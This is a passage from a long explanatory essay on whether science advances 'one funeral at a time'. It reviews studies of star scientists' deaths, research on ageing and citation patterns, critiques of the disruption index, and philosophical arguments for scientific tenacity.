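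The articles related to the matched papers formed 31,142 comparison subfields, belonging to 5,809 living stars. The two groups looked similar in the year of the death. Affected subfields had 76 papers on average and comparison subfields had 77, and the star's collaborators had written about 11 per cent of the papers in both groups.

### Comparing the change before and after

Each comparison subfield takes on the death year of the subfield it matches, so that both have a "before" and an "after". The economists then compared how much the two groups changed. Suppose that output falls from 10 papers a year to 8 in a comparison subfield and from 10 to 9 in an affected one. The affected subfield kept 90 per cent of its output and the comparison subfield kept 80 per cent. The estimated effect of the death is then 0.9/0.8, or 1.125, a gain of 12.5 per cent even though the affected subfield shrank.

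The made-up numbers fall to match the real data, in which publication in both groups peaks about two years before the death and then declines. When the economists report that work by other scientists "increased" after a death, they mean that it declined more slowly than in the matched subfields.

In symbols, the expected number of papers y in subfield i in year t is

E(y_it) = exp[β₀ + β₁ After_it + β₂ (After_it × Treated_i) + f(Age_it) + δ_t + γ_i]

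After is 1 in the years following the death, real or assigned, and 0 before it. Treated is 1 if the star really died. The term f(Age) controls for the usual rise and fall of a subfield as it ages, δ for effects specific to a calendar year, such as the growing number of journals, and γ for permanent features of the subfield. β₁ captures changes around the date of death that both groups share, so β₂ measures the effect of the death itself. Because the equation is exponential, the percentage effect is e^β₂ − 1. For papers by non-collaborators, the estimate of β₂ is 0.082, which gives 8.6 per cent.

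This assumes that the two groups would have moved in parallel if the star had lived. Nobody can check that directly, but the groups moved together before the deaths. The rise in work by non-collaborators after the deaths also appears when the economists look only at sudden deaths, which no one could plan for.

### How much changed

| Papers written by | Change relative to matched subfields | 95 per cent range |
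|---|---|---|
| The star's collaborators | −20.7% | −29% to −11% |
| Everyone else | +8.6% | +3% to +15% |
| All authors | +5.2% | −1% to +11% |

Suppose a subfield would have produced 100 papers if the star had lived, 11 by collaborators and 89 by others. After the death, the collaborators write 20.7 per cent fewer, or 8.7 papers, and the others write 8.6 per cent more, or 96.7. The total is 105.4, a rise of 5.4 per cent, which is close to the 5.2 per cent that the economists estimated separately. The collaborators' steep decline removes only 2.3 papers because they write so few of the subfield's papers, while the others' modest gain adds 7.7.

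The estimate for total output is the least certain of the three, since its range includes zero. The economists also excluded the star's own papers from both groups, so that the death would not automatically lower output. If the star had been writing five papers for every hundred by other people, losing them would cancel almost the whole gain. The evidence that a death changes who works in a subfield is therefore much clearer than the evidence that it changes how much work gets done.

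The numbers are also small in absolute terms. Non-collaborators published about 3.3 papers a year in the average subfield, so an 8.6 per cent increase is one extra paper every three or four years. A star had nearly seven subfields on average, which makes about two extra papers a year across a dead star's subfields. The percentages are average differences over all the years after a death, not annual growth rates, as Undark describes them. Growth of 8.6 per cent a year would increase output by half within five years. The gap does widen over time, however, and the economists saw no sign of it closing.

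Grants followed the same pattern. The number of NIH awards supporting collaborators' papers fell by 23 per cent, and the number supporting non-collaborators' papers rose by 12 per cent.

### Who came in, and with what

The extra papers were good, at least by citations. The economists ranked every paper against all others published in the same year and estimated the effect separately for each rank.

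| Citation rank among papers of the same year | Change in papers by non-collaborators |
|---|---|
| Bottom quarter | −3% |
| Second quarter | +1% |
| Third quarter | +3% |
| 75th to 95th percentile | +13% |
| 95th to 99th percentile | +26% |
| Top 1 per cent | +38% |

The changes in the lower three quarters are too small to distinguish from zero, and above that the effect rises steadily. The top line is less dramatic than it looks because papers in that group are so rare. In more than a third of the subfields, no non-collaborator published one before or after the death.

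The extra papers came mostly from scientists who had published little or nothing in the star's subfield. The economists found this by calculating what share of each author's earlier publications fell inside the subfield. Rivals who had been competing with the star on the same problem would have had a high share. The newcomers were rarely beginners, though. Across all the papers in the subfields, only 1.24 per cent were by scientists publishing for the first time.

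Planck imagined a generation that grows up with the new idea, but here experienced scientists moved over from other topics. This is a kind of replacement rather than conversion, since the people in the subfield change, but the entrants can be any age. A field could renew itself this way without waiting for newly trained scientists.

The newcomers mostly worked on the subfield's central questions. The number of papers close in content to the star's own rose by about 10 per cent, while the number of more distant papers hardly rose. But the newcomers drew more on recent literature and on work from outside the subfield. Papers that cited nothing from within the subfield rose by 14 per cent, while papers that cited some of it did not increase. Papers that did not cite the star rose by 16 per cent, but papers that did cite the star also rose, by 8 per cent, so the newcomers as a group were not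 ignoring the star's work.

Azoulay told Undark that different ideas come into the subfield, but "it's still recognizably the same subfield." He said he and his co-authors do not know whether the newcomers were turning against the star. Their one indirect test used the disruption index, which scores a paper higher when later papers cite it without citing the works it drew on. By that measure, which has problems, the new papers did not radically displace the old ones.

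### Why outsiders had stayed away

Star scientists die at more or less arbitrary times, so it is reasonable to treat the changes above as effects of the deaths. The evidence for why those changes happen is weaker. To test possible explanations, the economists divided the subfields into halves, for instance by how often other scientists had cited the star, and estimated the effect in each half. But eminence is not randomly assigned, and highly cited stars may work on problems that would have attracted outsiders anyway. Azoulay and colleagues warn that these comparisons yield only correlations.

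The simplest explanation, that stars use formal power to block people, is very unlikely. In the five years before they died, only three of the 452 stars sat on an NIH review panel and only three edited a journal, and dropping them from the sample barely changed the results. But this count doesn't cover anonymous refereeing, which needs no official post and leaves no public record.

The economists' preferred explanation is that a famous scientist's dominance of a subfield deters outsiders, who work on something else instead. If that is right, papers by non-collaborators should increase more after the deaths of more eminent scientists, and they did.

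| Measure of the star's standing | Less eminent half | More eminent half |
|---|---|---|
| Publications | +6% | +12% |
| Citations | +4% | +13% |
| NIH funding | +1% | +18% |
| Share of the subfield's papers | +7% | +13% |

All four comparisons point in the same direction, but judging from the published standard errors, only the funding gap is larger than chance would easily produce.

Two outside researchers described to Undark how deterrence might work. Kevin Zollman, a philosopher of science at Carnegie Mellon University, said that scientists have more ideas than they have time to pursue, and may drop one that would take a lot of effort to get accepted. Aaron Clauset, who studies academic careers at the University of Colorado Boulder, said that many people in a field are invested in a star's ideas, so the star can have power over the field without doing anything.

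Competition for grant money and journal space could also explain these results. A star's laboratory uses some of a subfield's limited supply of both, and more becomes available to others when the star dies and the collaborators slow down. Undark raises one version of this, in which journal editors who were getting fewer papers from the star's group accepted more from strangers. On this account, nobody had been afraid of the star. It also predicts that the effect will be largest where the star had the most funding, and the comparison by funding is the clearest of the four. The economists never contacted the newcomers, so they do not know why those scientists entered the field, or even whether they had heard about the death. A survey might have shown whether fear of the star or a lack of money and journal space had kept them out.

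The economists then looked at only the more highly cited stars and asked what made their subfields easier or harder to enter after the stars died. The figures again measure the rise in papers by non-collaborators, and they are again only correlations.

| Feature of the subfield before the death | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Papers similar to one another in content | +22% | +7% |
| Papers that cite others in the subfield | +17% | +10% |
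| Authors who share the same co-authors | +14% | +7% |
| Editorials written by the star's collaborators | +16% | +9% |
| Star's collaborators on NIH review panels | +14% | −8% |
| Collaborators' share of the subfield's NIH funding | +19% | +9% |

The first three rows measure how close-knit a subfield is, and the last three measure how much control the star's collaborators have over publishing and money. On every measure, outsiders entered less in subfields that scored high. But the economists say the differences between close-knit and loose subfields are not statistically significant, and those in the last three rows are not always significant either. The −8 per cent figure comes from fewer than a tenth of these subfields, and its range runs from about −23 to +11 per cent.

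The economists interpret the last three rows as influence "from beyond the grave": the star's friends on panels and editorial boards may go on favouring the star's approach. This is possible, and it need not conflict with the earlier finding that well-connected stars did no special favours for their co-authors, because keeping outsiders out is different from helping co-authors. Close-knit subfields could also be hard to enter without anyone keeping outsiders out. If everyone in a subfield uses the same difficult technique, an outsider has to learn it first, whether or not the star is alive.

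The stars who died youngest account for most of the effect, and for older stars it is small and uncertain. If scientists become more obstructive with age, as is popularly believed, the effect should have been largest when the oldest stars died. Perhaps the older stars no longer had much influence over their subfields, but in that case those subfields had moved on before the stars died. The gains were also largest where the star's work had been losing momentum in the years before the death, so some of these subfields may already have been overdue for new ideas.

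### What entry does not measure

Azoulay and colleagues counted papers, which show where scientists chose to work but not whether they agreed with the star. A newcomer might accept everything the star believed and still bring in a new method. The surviving collaborators published less, but they may have done so without changing their minds. The study therefore leaves open whether opponents rarely convert and whether fields change mainly by cohort replacement, and it offers only indirect evidence on whether resistance is irrational.

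The study found no increase in the newcomers' total publications or grants, so it does not show that science as a whole speeds up after a star dies. The newcomers had moved effort from other topics, which presumably lost the papers that the star's subfield gained. Whether that was an improvement depends on what those other topics would have produced, which nobody knows.

The economists became more careful over time about criticizing star scientists. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin wrote in the abstract of their working paper that stars tend to hold on to their position "a bit too long". The published abstract omits the remark, and in the conclusion they decline to offer policy advice. They suggest that control by a few people might help a young field by giving everyone shared methods and assumptions, and that the prospect of shaping a field may encourage scientists to take risks early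 on. Graff Zivin told Inverse for *The Death of a Famous Scientist Breathes New Life Into Their Field*, "We are NOT saying that stars are bad for science."

Most scientists leave their fields by retiring rather than dying. A retired scientist may still referee papers, advise former students and attend conferences, so a retirement could have a weaker effect than a death.

### Ordinary science and revolutions

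The 2019 paper's title alludes to the classic claim that older scientists resist revolutionary theories, but the economists write that this claim "has received little empirical support", citing the studies of Darwin's contemporaries and of Jeans. They distinguish revolutions from what Kuhn called normal science, the everyday work of people who share a basic framework. They argue that biomedicine has been in a period of normal science since around 1970, when molecular biologists settled on a common account of how genetic information flows.

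They argue that a scientist's standing matters more in normal science than in a scientific revolution. A revolutionary theory with strong evidence behind it is very hard to ignore, so even its opponents have to deal with it. In normal science, no single result is decisive. Many reasonable lines of work compete for attention and money, and a famous name can decide which ones get them.

This would explain why historians find so little sign of Planck's principle in major theory changes while economists find something like it in biomedicine. But none of the 3,076 subfields in the data went through a revolution, so the claim about revolutions rests on the older historical studies, which have small samples.

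The argument also depends on timing, because ignoring a new theory puts scientists at a disadvantage only after the decisive evidence has arrived. Before that, the theory looks like one more unorthodox proposal, and outsiders who might have worked on it face the same discouragement as anyone else. Continental drift spent forty years in that position. The study of star scientists' deaths suggests, though no one has tested this, that eminent opponents could have slowed the collection of the ocean-floor data, even if they could not resist the results.

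### Repeats and other fields

The economists expected their findings to vary between fields. Where research needs expensive shared equipment, as in particle physics, they thought that whoever controls the equipment would probably choose successors from inside. Where people work alone or in very small groups, as in pure mathematics, outsiders might face fewer barriers. They tested this only within medicine, where about a tenth of the subfields relied heavily on clinical trials, which need large organisations to run. The estimates for those subfields were similar in size but too imprecise to support a firm conclusion.

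Nobody appears to have repeated the test of entry in another field. IDEAS, an index of economics research, lists the works that cite *Does science advance one funeral at a time?*, with entries up to 2026. Several are about star deaths, including papers by Rajat Khanna and Myra Mohnen, but their titles suggest that they follow the star's collaborators, as Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang did. *Filling the Gap* examines how losing a collaborator affects research inside companies. *Knowledge Transmission Across Ages* (2024) compares what happens to patent inventors who lose older and younger collaborators. These studies can show how much people learn from their colleagues, but little about whether those colleagues had been keeping anyone out.

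A later study, *Limited Diffusion of Scientific Knowledge Forecasts Collapse* (2023), uses the same subfields to examine why some areas of research collapse. It treats the star deaths as a complication to adjust for, so it reuses the data without providing a new test.

Statisticians have found problems with the type of equation that Azoulay and colleagues used. *Proportional Treatment Effects in Staggered Settings* (Moreau-Kastler, 2025) examines cases where the event happens to different units in different years. The equation then partly compares units that have just had the event with units that had it long ago, and the older cases make a poor baseline if the effect on them is still growing. The deaths of star scientists are such a case, since they run from 1975 to 2003 and their effect grows with time.

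Liu and Vazquez-Bare (2026), in *Post-Matching Two-Way Fixed Effects Estimation*, found a related problem in studies that match units first and then pool all the years. Such studies never match the early and late cases to each other, so comparisons between them can be misleading even when the effect is constant.

Neither paper re-analyses the star deaths, but there are reasons to think the problem is limited. For every affected subfield, the 2019 study has ten comparison subfields, none of which lost a star, so the bad comparisons probably carry little weight. If the effect grows over time, using earlier deaths as a baseline would also tend to understate it. When the economists used a simple linear equation instead of their own, the rise in papers by non-collaborators was 12 per cent rather than 8.6, though a linear equation can have the same problem. Si and Wang checked their collaborator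 study with newer estimators designed for events in different years, and the results held. Someone could do the same for the 2019 study fairly easily, since the journal has published its dataset.

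## How scientists' publications change over a career

The studies of star deaths cover a few hundred prominent biomedical researchers, and the historical studies cover a few controversies. Neither shows whether ordinary scientists hold on to old ideas as they get older. Publication databases can help because they record what millions of scientists cited over whole careers.

*Aging and the Narrowing of Scientific Innovation*, published in *Science* in May 2026, is the largest analysis so far. Haochuan Cui, Yiling Lin, Lingfei Wu and James Evans studied 12.5 million scientists who had published at least three papers between 1960 and 2020, counting career age from each scientist's first publication.

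The study distinguished two kinds of creativity. A paper is novel if it connects ideas that nobody had connected before, measured by unusual combinations of references. It is disruptive if it replaces established ideas, measured by the disruption index. Novelty rose with career age and disruption fell. Among the 64,385 scientists whose careers lasted forty years or more, the chance of writing one of the most disruptive 10 per cent of papers fell sharply in every field, from mathematics to social science.

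### Older references

Scientists also cite older work as their careers progress. According to Pittwire, the University of Pittsburgh's news site, the average age of the papers they cite rises by about one month with each year of a career. The paper a scientist cites most often typically came out two years before their own first paper, so many scientists probably encountered it as students. Cui and his co-authors call this the "nostalgia effect".

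An earlier preprint, *Aging Scientists and Slowed Advance* (Cui, Wu and Evans, 2022), found that the average age of cited works rises from eight years to twelve over a forty-year career, and the share of references at least ten years old rises from 25 to 40 per cent. Mathematicians cite the oldest literature, at about 13 years on average, and computer scientists the youngest, at about 7. References aged faster for scientists whose most successful paper came early, and more slowly for those who changed institution or topic or worked with younger colleagues.

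In Steimer (2026), *New research shows scientific innovation narrows as scientists age*, a University of Chicago article, Evans says older scientists are "largely immune to new ideas and actively fight against them". A rise of one month a year in the average age of the works a scientist cites is weak support for that claim. A scientist who never read anything new would cite the same works every year, and the average age of those works would rise by twelve months a year. The average would rise by one month a year if a scientist took only about one reference in twelve from a fixed list and kept the rest as up to date as ever.

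Which paper a scientist cites most also depends partly on how long they have had to cite it. Someone who publishes one paper a year for forty years has forty chances to cite a work that came out before their first paper, but only twenty to cite one that appeared halfway through. The paper they cite most would therefore tend to be an early one even if they gave every work equal attention.

### How seniors might pass old references on

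Cui and his co-authors argue that senior scientists' habits spread to their juniors. Heads of laboratories choose the problems and train the newcomers, and referees can ask authors to cite work the referees already know. To test this, the team looked at citation patterns within research groups and compared preprints, which scientists post before peer review, with the published papers. They concluded from both that older researchers push younger ones towards older literature.

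Such patterns have innocent explanations. A student who joins a laboratory works on its problems and needs to know the literature on them. A referee who points out that someone ran the same experiment fifteen years ago adds an old reference and improves the paper. Wu himself told Pittwire that he recommends twenty-year-old papers on network theory to his students, and he sees this as one way to keep a field's earlier work from being forgotten.

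Cui and colleagues think the effect extends to whole fields. In their 2022 preprint, they found that research topics turned over more slowly in fields where a larger share of scientists were twenty or more years into their careers. They also found that ageing predicted a later slowdown much better than a slowdown predicted later ageing, but acknowledged that this could not identify causes. Students might, for instance, avoid a field that is running out of good problems, so that the field ages some years before the slowdown shows up in a count of topics.

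### The end of mandatory retirement

Until 1994, American universities could make professors retire at 70. Britain made no comparable change that year, so the researchers compared the age of references in American and British papers before and after 1994. American references became older relative to British ones, and the researchers concluded that ending mandatory retirement "caused a sustained shift toward citing older literature".

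Julien Larrègue and Yves Gingras, who study science at two universities in Quebec, dispute this in *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation* (2026). They point out that the difference between the countries is statistically significant only in 1998 and 1999, and even then it is only about 0.3 years, or less than four months.

The 3.6-month gap is small, but too large to come from a simple ageing of the workforce. If scientists' references get older by one month per career year, the average American author's career would have to lengthen by more than three and a half years relative to the British average, within about five years of the change. Even a workforce that nobody joined or left would age by only one year each year. Nintil also notes that the end of mandatory retirement explains little of the ageing of American scientists, most of which comes from the large baby-boom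 generation growing older. The retirement explanation could still hold if senior scientists led their juniors to cite much older work, but the size of that effect is in question.

Larrègue and Gingras also extended the comparison over several decades. The average age of references rose steadily in both countries, and the rise began long before 1994. This alone doesn't refute the original study, since comparing the two countries is meant to remove any trend they share. A more serious problem is that in the study's own data the countries begin to diverge around 1989, five years too early. Web of Science, a more carefully curated database, shows essentially no gap, with an average reference age between 1995 and 2024 of 9.9 years in Britain and 10 in the United States.

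### What the disruption index counts

Russell Funk and Jason Owen-Smith introduced the disruption index in 2017. To score a paper, one sorts the later papers into three groups:

- N_F cite the paper but none of its references.
- N_B cite both the paper and at least one of its references.
- N_R cite at least one of its references but not the paper itself.

The score is

D = (N_F − N_B) / (N_F + N_B + N_R)

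and runs from −1 to +1. The idea is that when a new method replaces an old one, people who use it stop citing the old one.

Larrègue and Gingras object that a paper can get a high score from very few citations. If only three later papers are counted, and two cite the paper without its references while one cites both, the score is (2 − 1)/3, or 0.33, but that would not make the paper a breakthrough. With so few papers, small changes can also alter the score a great deal.

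| Case | N_F | N_B | N_R | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three later papers | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.33 |
| The paper lists one more reference, which one of the two also cites | 1 | 2 | 0 | −0.33 |
| Seven more papers cite only the references | 2 | 1 | 7 | 0.10 |

Their other main objection is to the comparison between countries. Cui and his co-authors reported that countries with younger scientists, such as China and India, tend to produce more disruptive work, and labelled a few countries on a chart. Larrègue and Gingras redrew the chart from the same data with more labels. Iraq came first, with 57.5 per cent of its papers scoring above zero for disruption, and Nigeria second, with 56 per cent. India came 26th, with 34.3 per cent, and China 66th, with 26.9 per cent. Yet Iraqi, Nigerian and Chinese scientists have nearly the same average career age, between five and six years.

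Larrègue and Gingras suggest that the index reflects referencing habits, such as citing local work instead of the international literature. Missing data could produce the same ranking. OpenAlex, the chart's database, leaves out references to works it doesn't hold. If it holds few of the works that Iraqi papers cite, it will record few later papers as citing both an Iraqi paper and its references, which raises the Iraqi paper's score.

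*Edge Factors* (Packalen, 2018) gives a quite different ranking. It uses the wording of biomedical papers to rank countries by how readily their papers build on recent ideas. China was among the leaders in basic science and research tools but was slow to take up new clinical ideas.

### Could the decline with age be an artefact?

Random errors in the scores of little-cited papers mostly cancel out over millions of papers, so they cannot explain a steady fall over a career. For measurement error to produce such a fall, something other than the quality of scientists' ideas has to change with age and lower the index.

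The length of reference lists might cause this. In *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*, Huang and Xie (2026) analysed 47 million papers and showed that the more works a paper cites, the lower its disruption score tends to be. This is because later authors who cite the paper are more likely to also cite one of its references. The average score turns negative at about 11 references and levels off near zero beyond about 30. The same pattern appeared when Huang and Xie shuffled the citations at random, so it isn't evidence about the papers' ideas.

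Huang and Xie re-examined a well-known 2019 paper in which Wu, Evans and Dashun Wang found that small teams are more disruptive than large ones. Large teams cite more works. When Huang and Xie deleted references at random until papers from teams of every size had reference lists of similar length, the large teams scored as more disruptive. They didn't test career age, but if senior scientists' papers have longer reference lists, perhaps because senior scientists lead larger teams, the longer lists would make scientists look less disruptive as they age.

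Citing one's own work could also lower the disruption score. In Chemistry World's *Scientists produce more novel but less disruptive work as they age*, Wu attributes the decline to older researchers building on their earlier work. A scientist with thirty papers has more of their own work to cite than a beginner does, and later authors who cite the newest paper will often cite an earlier one too. The score then falls even if the new paper is as original as the scientist's first.

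Changes over time can also be mistaken for effects of age. Anyone with a forty-year career between 1960 and 2020 started by 1980 and was still publishing in 2000 or later. Average disruption scores fell across science during those decades. Unless the analysis ranked each paper against others from the same year, some of that general fall would appear as an effect of age.

Researchers disagree about whether the general fall in disruptiveness is real. Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Funk reported it in 2023. In August 2026 *Nature* published a rebuttal by Vincent Holst and others, which attributes most of the fall to faulty data, according to *The Economist* article *Maybe scientific progress isn't slowing after all*. Part of the dispute is about papers with no recorded references. Any such paper that is cited automatically scores 1, because later authors cannot be counted as citing references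 missing from the database. Park, Leahey and Funk had already replied in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* (2025) that Holst's dataset was full of works nobody would expect to have references, including 456 *For Dummies* guides. When they left out every paper without references, the average score still fell by about 15 percentile points between 1945 and 2010.

Either outcome would weaken the case that age causes the decline over a career. If the fall is real, some of that decline may be due to when the papers were published rather than the scientist's age. If the fall comes from missing references, the papers most likely to have inflated scores are those that today's oldest scientists wrote when they were young.

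### Replies from the authors' side

Cui and his co-authors do not appear to have replied directly to Larrègue and Gingras, but Wu and Evans have each published work relevant to the criticism. In *Innovation by Displacement*, Li, Lin and Wu (2025) argue that the disruption index measures something real. The scientists they interviewed described breakthroughs more as displacing a dominant idea than as combining ideas in new ways. They also found that novelty and disruption are negatively correlated across 41 million papers, which supports treating the two as different things but doesn't remove the effect of long reference lists on the index. According to Larrègue and Gingras, *The covariation of disruption indices with researchers' self-assessments*, by Leibel, Tekles and colleagues, found that the index does not correlate with scientists' opinions of their own papers.

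Evans's later work changes how to interpret the result about age. *Generalization and the Rise of System-level Creativity in Science* (Fang and Evans, 2025) divides citations into three types according to what else the citing paper cites. A citation is foundational if the citing paper also cites more works that build on the original paper than works the original drew on. It is extensional if the citing paper cites more of the works the original drew on, and generalizing if it cites neither kind. Citations of software, datasets and standard methods are often generalizing, because researchers only want to use them.

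Fang and Evans found that about 74 per cent of the citations that raise a paper's disruption score were generalizing, and that the foundational measure was better than the disruption index at identifying Nobel Prize-winning papers. Older scientists' papers received a much smaller share of generalizing citations but a slightly larger share of foundational ones. Much of the decline in disruption may therefore come from older scientists writing fewer papers that other people use as tools. The decline gives little reason to think that they stop opening new lines of research. These measures depend on citation patterns, however, and Larrègue and Gingras reject all attempts to infer breakthroughs from them.

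### Scientists who change fields

Lin, Risha and colleagues (2026), in *The Longevity of Innovation*, asked whether the decline is the same for everyone. Yiling Lin and Wu worked on this paper too, with Zak Risha and Leahey. They measured how quickly scientists enter new fields with the formula

F ∼ N^β

where N is the number of papers a scientist has published, F is the number of fields those papers cover, and β shows how fast the scientist branches out. The economist and psychologist Herbert Simon had a β of 0.72, and the physicist Giovanni Abbiendi had one of 0.23. If two scientists with those values each started in one field, the first would have worked in about 27 fields by the hundredth paper, and the second in about three.

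Among 87,419 scientists with careers of at least forty years, the chance of writing one of the most disruptive 5 per cent of papers fell with career age in every group, although the abstract describes the decline as a feature of scientists who stay in narrow fields. The quarter with the highest β had a higher chance throughout, and late in their careers they were about as disruptive as specialists were at the start of theirs. They were also less likely to rely on works from their student years, and they published fewer papers per year.

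If this is right, attachment to early reading depends on how a scientist works as well as on age. Moving to a new field makes a senior scientist a newcomer, like the experienced outsiders who entered a star's subfield after the star's death. But scientists with a high β also write more of their papers alone, and solo papers tend to have short reference lists, which raise the disruption score. Lin and colleagues also calculated β from whole careers, so we can't tell from it whether a specialist who switched fields at fifty would become more disruptive.

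### Evidence that does not need the index

In *Age and the Trying Out of New Ideas*, Mikko Packalen, an economist at the University of Waterloo, and Jay Bhattacharya, then at Stanford, tracked new ideas through the words scientists used rather than through citations. They listed the words and short phrases in the titles and abstracts of biomedical papers in the MEDLINE database and found when each term first appeared. They counted a paper as trying out a recent idea if it used a recently coined term. According to Physics Today's *Young scientists more likely to create and adopt innovative ideas* (2015), scientists were significantly more likely to do this in the first 10 to 15 years of their careers. The papers that tried out the newest ideas typically had a young first author and a more experienced last author, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that senior scientists mainly hold their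 juniors back.

This is better evidence of an age difference than the disruption index, since longer reference lists cannot affect it. But it measures the use of new terms, and people can use a term without accepting the idea behind it. A chemist who wrote a paper in 1970 to show that polywater did not exist would have counted as trying out a new idea.

*The effects of aging of scientists on their publication and citation patterns* (Gingras, Larivière and colleagues, 2008) studied 6,388 university professors in Quebec who published between 2000 and 2007. Using their actual ages, it found that professors cited increasingly recent work until about 40, and then steadily older work. Cui and his co-authors found that references age from the start of a career, so the two studies agree only about the second half of a career. They may differ because Gingras and colleagues compared professors of different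 ages at one time instead of following the same people, and professors hired in the 1960s may always have had different habits from those hired in the 1990s.

In that paper Gingras took a rising age of references to mean that professors were moving away from the research front. In 2026 he and Larrègue called the preference for recent references a value judgement, and noted that sociologists still cite Karl Marx and Émile Durkheim heavily. The later position seems better, because the value of recent literature differs so much between fields, and in mathematics, for example, old proofs remain valid.

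The Quebec data also show that older scientists can do important work while citing older literature. Among professors who were still publishing, the average number of papers in the most highly cited 10 per cent kept rising until age 70. Part of this rise occurs because professors who have run out of ideas tend to stop publishing and drop out of the average. Ohio State University's *Scientists hit their creative peak early in their careers* reports a similar effect among biomedical scientists who published between 1980 and 2009. The least innovative tended to leave research early, so averages by age can hide a decline in the people who remain.

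### Attachment and refusal

Together, these records show that scientists tend to cite older work and use fewer new terms as their careers progress. The evidence that they stop producing important ideas is much weaker. Planck's principle, however, is about scientists refusing to accept new ideas that are true. Citation records can't show this, because they don't include which new ideas were true or which scientists had considered them. A scientist who never cites a new theory may have rejected it, or may work on a problem to which it doesn't apply.

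A paper that cites old work can still contain a new idea. When Planck began quantum theory in 1900, he used a link between entropy and probability that Boltzmann had published in 1877. Someone judging him by the age of that reference would have thought he was attached to the past.

The 2022 preprint by Cui and colleagues came closest to measuring resistance. They used a computer model to sort 236 million citations by purpose, and counted a citation as critical if it contrasted or compared one work with another. The share of papers with at least one critical citation rose by about 15 per cent over thirty years of a career, and the critics were disproportionately older than the people they criticised. Peter Higgs's papers on the particle now named after him drew critical citations mostly from scientists older than Higgs and supportive ones from younger scientists. Higgs was right, but he is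 a single, hand-picked example. The count of critical citations can also include comparisons that don't reject either result, and some criticism of young scientists' papers is deserved.

For the 2026 article, annotators labelled 20,000 citation sentences by hand under a stricter definition, which required the citing author to challenge the cited work or express a different view. This excludes mere comparisons but still does not show who was right.

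The disruption index can give a high score to a paper that resists a new theory, as Albert Einstein's case shows. Cui and his co-authors write that he went "from disruptor to gatekeeper" when quantum mechanics threatened his view of the universe, according to Nautilus' *Is This Why Science Advances One Funeral at a Time?* (2026). His best-known attack on the theory is the 1935 paper he wrote at 56 with Boris Podolsky and Nathan Rosen, which argued that quantum mechanics was incomplete. Park and colleagues list it among the famous papers that cite no earlier work. Because it has no references, the index's formula gives it the highest possible score, 1.

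Asking scientists directly can separate their opinion of an idea from their willingness to use it. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) reports a study in which scientists judged research ideas proposed by AI systems. Senior scientists were less willing to adopt the ideas but did not rate their quality any lower, a difference their publications alone would not have shown. These scientists may have disliked taking ideas from a machine or had enough of their own.

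## When holding to an old view is reasonable

A scientist who rejects a new theory for good reasons may have the same publication record as one who rejects it out of pride. They differ in whether they have changed their views as much as the evidence warrants. Several philosophers have argued, though, that a field does best when some of its members don't follow the evidence this closely.

### Philosophers who defended stubbornness

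Kuhn quoted Planck's remark in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) and wrote that lifelong resistance, particularly from scientists with productive careers in the older tradition, violates no scientific standard. Every theory has unsolved problems, and a scientist who resists a new theory is confident that the old one will eventually solve its own. Kuhn thought ordinary research depends on the same confidence, since few people would spend years on a hard problem if they expected the theory to fail.

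Kuhn conceded that Priestley was unreasonable to defend phlogiston for as long as he did, but denied that resistance becomes unscientific at any particular point. He later argued that scientists share criteria for judging theories, such as accuracy and simplicity, but may weigh them differently. This makes it hard to see how a field ever agrees, and *Convergence on the Kuhnian view of theory choice* tries to solve this problem on Kuhn's own terms.

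Karl Popper, best known for saying that scientists should try to refute their theories, wrote in 1975 that "a limited amount of dogmatism is necessary for progress", because scientists cannot show the worth of rival theories unless someone tenaciously defends the old one. Paul Feyerabend recommended a "principle of tenacity", by which scientists choose the most promising theory and keep to it despite serious difficulties. He also wanted scientists to develop many rival theories at once. *Can Network Models of Science Do Without Pluralist Agents?* (Hallgren, Hyland and Albarracin, 2026) summarises his reason, which was that scientists can often see an accepted theory's failures only by comparing it with an incompatible alternative.

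Popper and Feyerabend were describing what is good for science, which does not make any particular holdout's opinion reasonable. Science can benefit from having someone defend an old view even if that view is wrong.

Because Kuhn and Feyerabend both cited Planck's remark, it became standard evidence for the view that scientific revolutions are not rational. John Blackmore, a biographer of Ernst Mach, objected in a three-page 1978 note, *Is Planck's 'Principle' True?* Mercier objects at more length, and his best example is the theory that the earth goes round the sun. When Copernicus proposed the theory, it fitted the data little better than its rivals, relied on clumsy fixes and could not explain why nobody feels the earth moving. Sixteenth-century scholars therefore had good reason to reject it. It gained supporters once Kepler introduced elliptical orbits and Galileo worked out the principles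 of motion. Mercier adds that Newton's theory of light persuaded many people before Newton had much authority, and that Planck himself won over most of his peers, not only the young.

These theories were all eventually accepted, and Mercier gives no counts, so the examples can't show how often a good argument fails. But they show that early rejection and later acceptance can both be reasonable responses to the evidence of the time. Mercier also thinks the cynical view does harm, because people who believe that opponents never change their minds stop asking opponents for their reasons, and then fail to persuade them because they never address those reasons.

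### Why a field may want some members on the less likely theory

Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, argues that a field can do badly because all its members follow the evidence. He imagines that in 1787 the evidence favours phlogiston over oxygen by 0.51 to 0.49, until Lavoisier does an experiment that reverses the numbers. If every chemist follows the evidence, they all work on phlogiston before the experiment and all switch to oxygen when they hear the result. Anyone directing chemistry would want some of them to switch more slowly, because evidence so nearly balanced could easily swing back.

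Kitcher, a philosopher of science, then works out how many people should be on each side. He starts with a simpler choice, between two methods of finding the structure of an important molecule. If n people use method i, the chance that it succeeds is

pᵢ(1 − e^(−kn))

where pᵢ is the method's chance of success with unlimited workers and k is how quickly extra workers help. Each additional person adds less than the one before. Kitcher assumes that the two methods cannot both succeed, so the field's total chance is the sum of the two. With N people available, the total is highest when the number using the better method is

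n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) / 2k

Suppose there are 100 chemists, k is 0.1, and the methods have potential chances of 60 and 30 per cent.

| How the chemists choose | Better method | Other method | Chance that the field succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone uses the better method | 100 | 0 | 60.0% |
| Best possible split | 53 | 47 | 89.4% |
| Everyone wants to win a prize | 68 | 32 | 88.7% |

Splitting researchers between the two methods raises the chance of success so much because the first few people on the other method add a lot to that chance, while the hundredth person on the better method adds almost nothing.

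In the last row, each chemist wants only the prize for finding the structure, and everyone using the successful method has an equal chance of winning it. Some therefore choose the less promising method because it has fewer competitors. In this example, their ambition brings the field within a percentage point of the best result, even though none of them cares about the field. But if a method needs a critical mass of workers before it produces anything, a chemist gains nothing by switching to it alone, and a large field can get stuck with everyone on the same method. Kitcher's remedy is for the head of a laboratory to switch and take the graduate students along.

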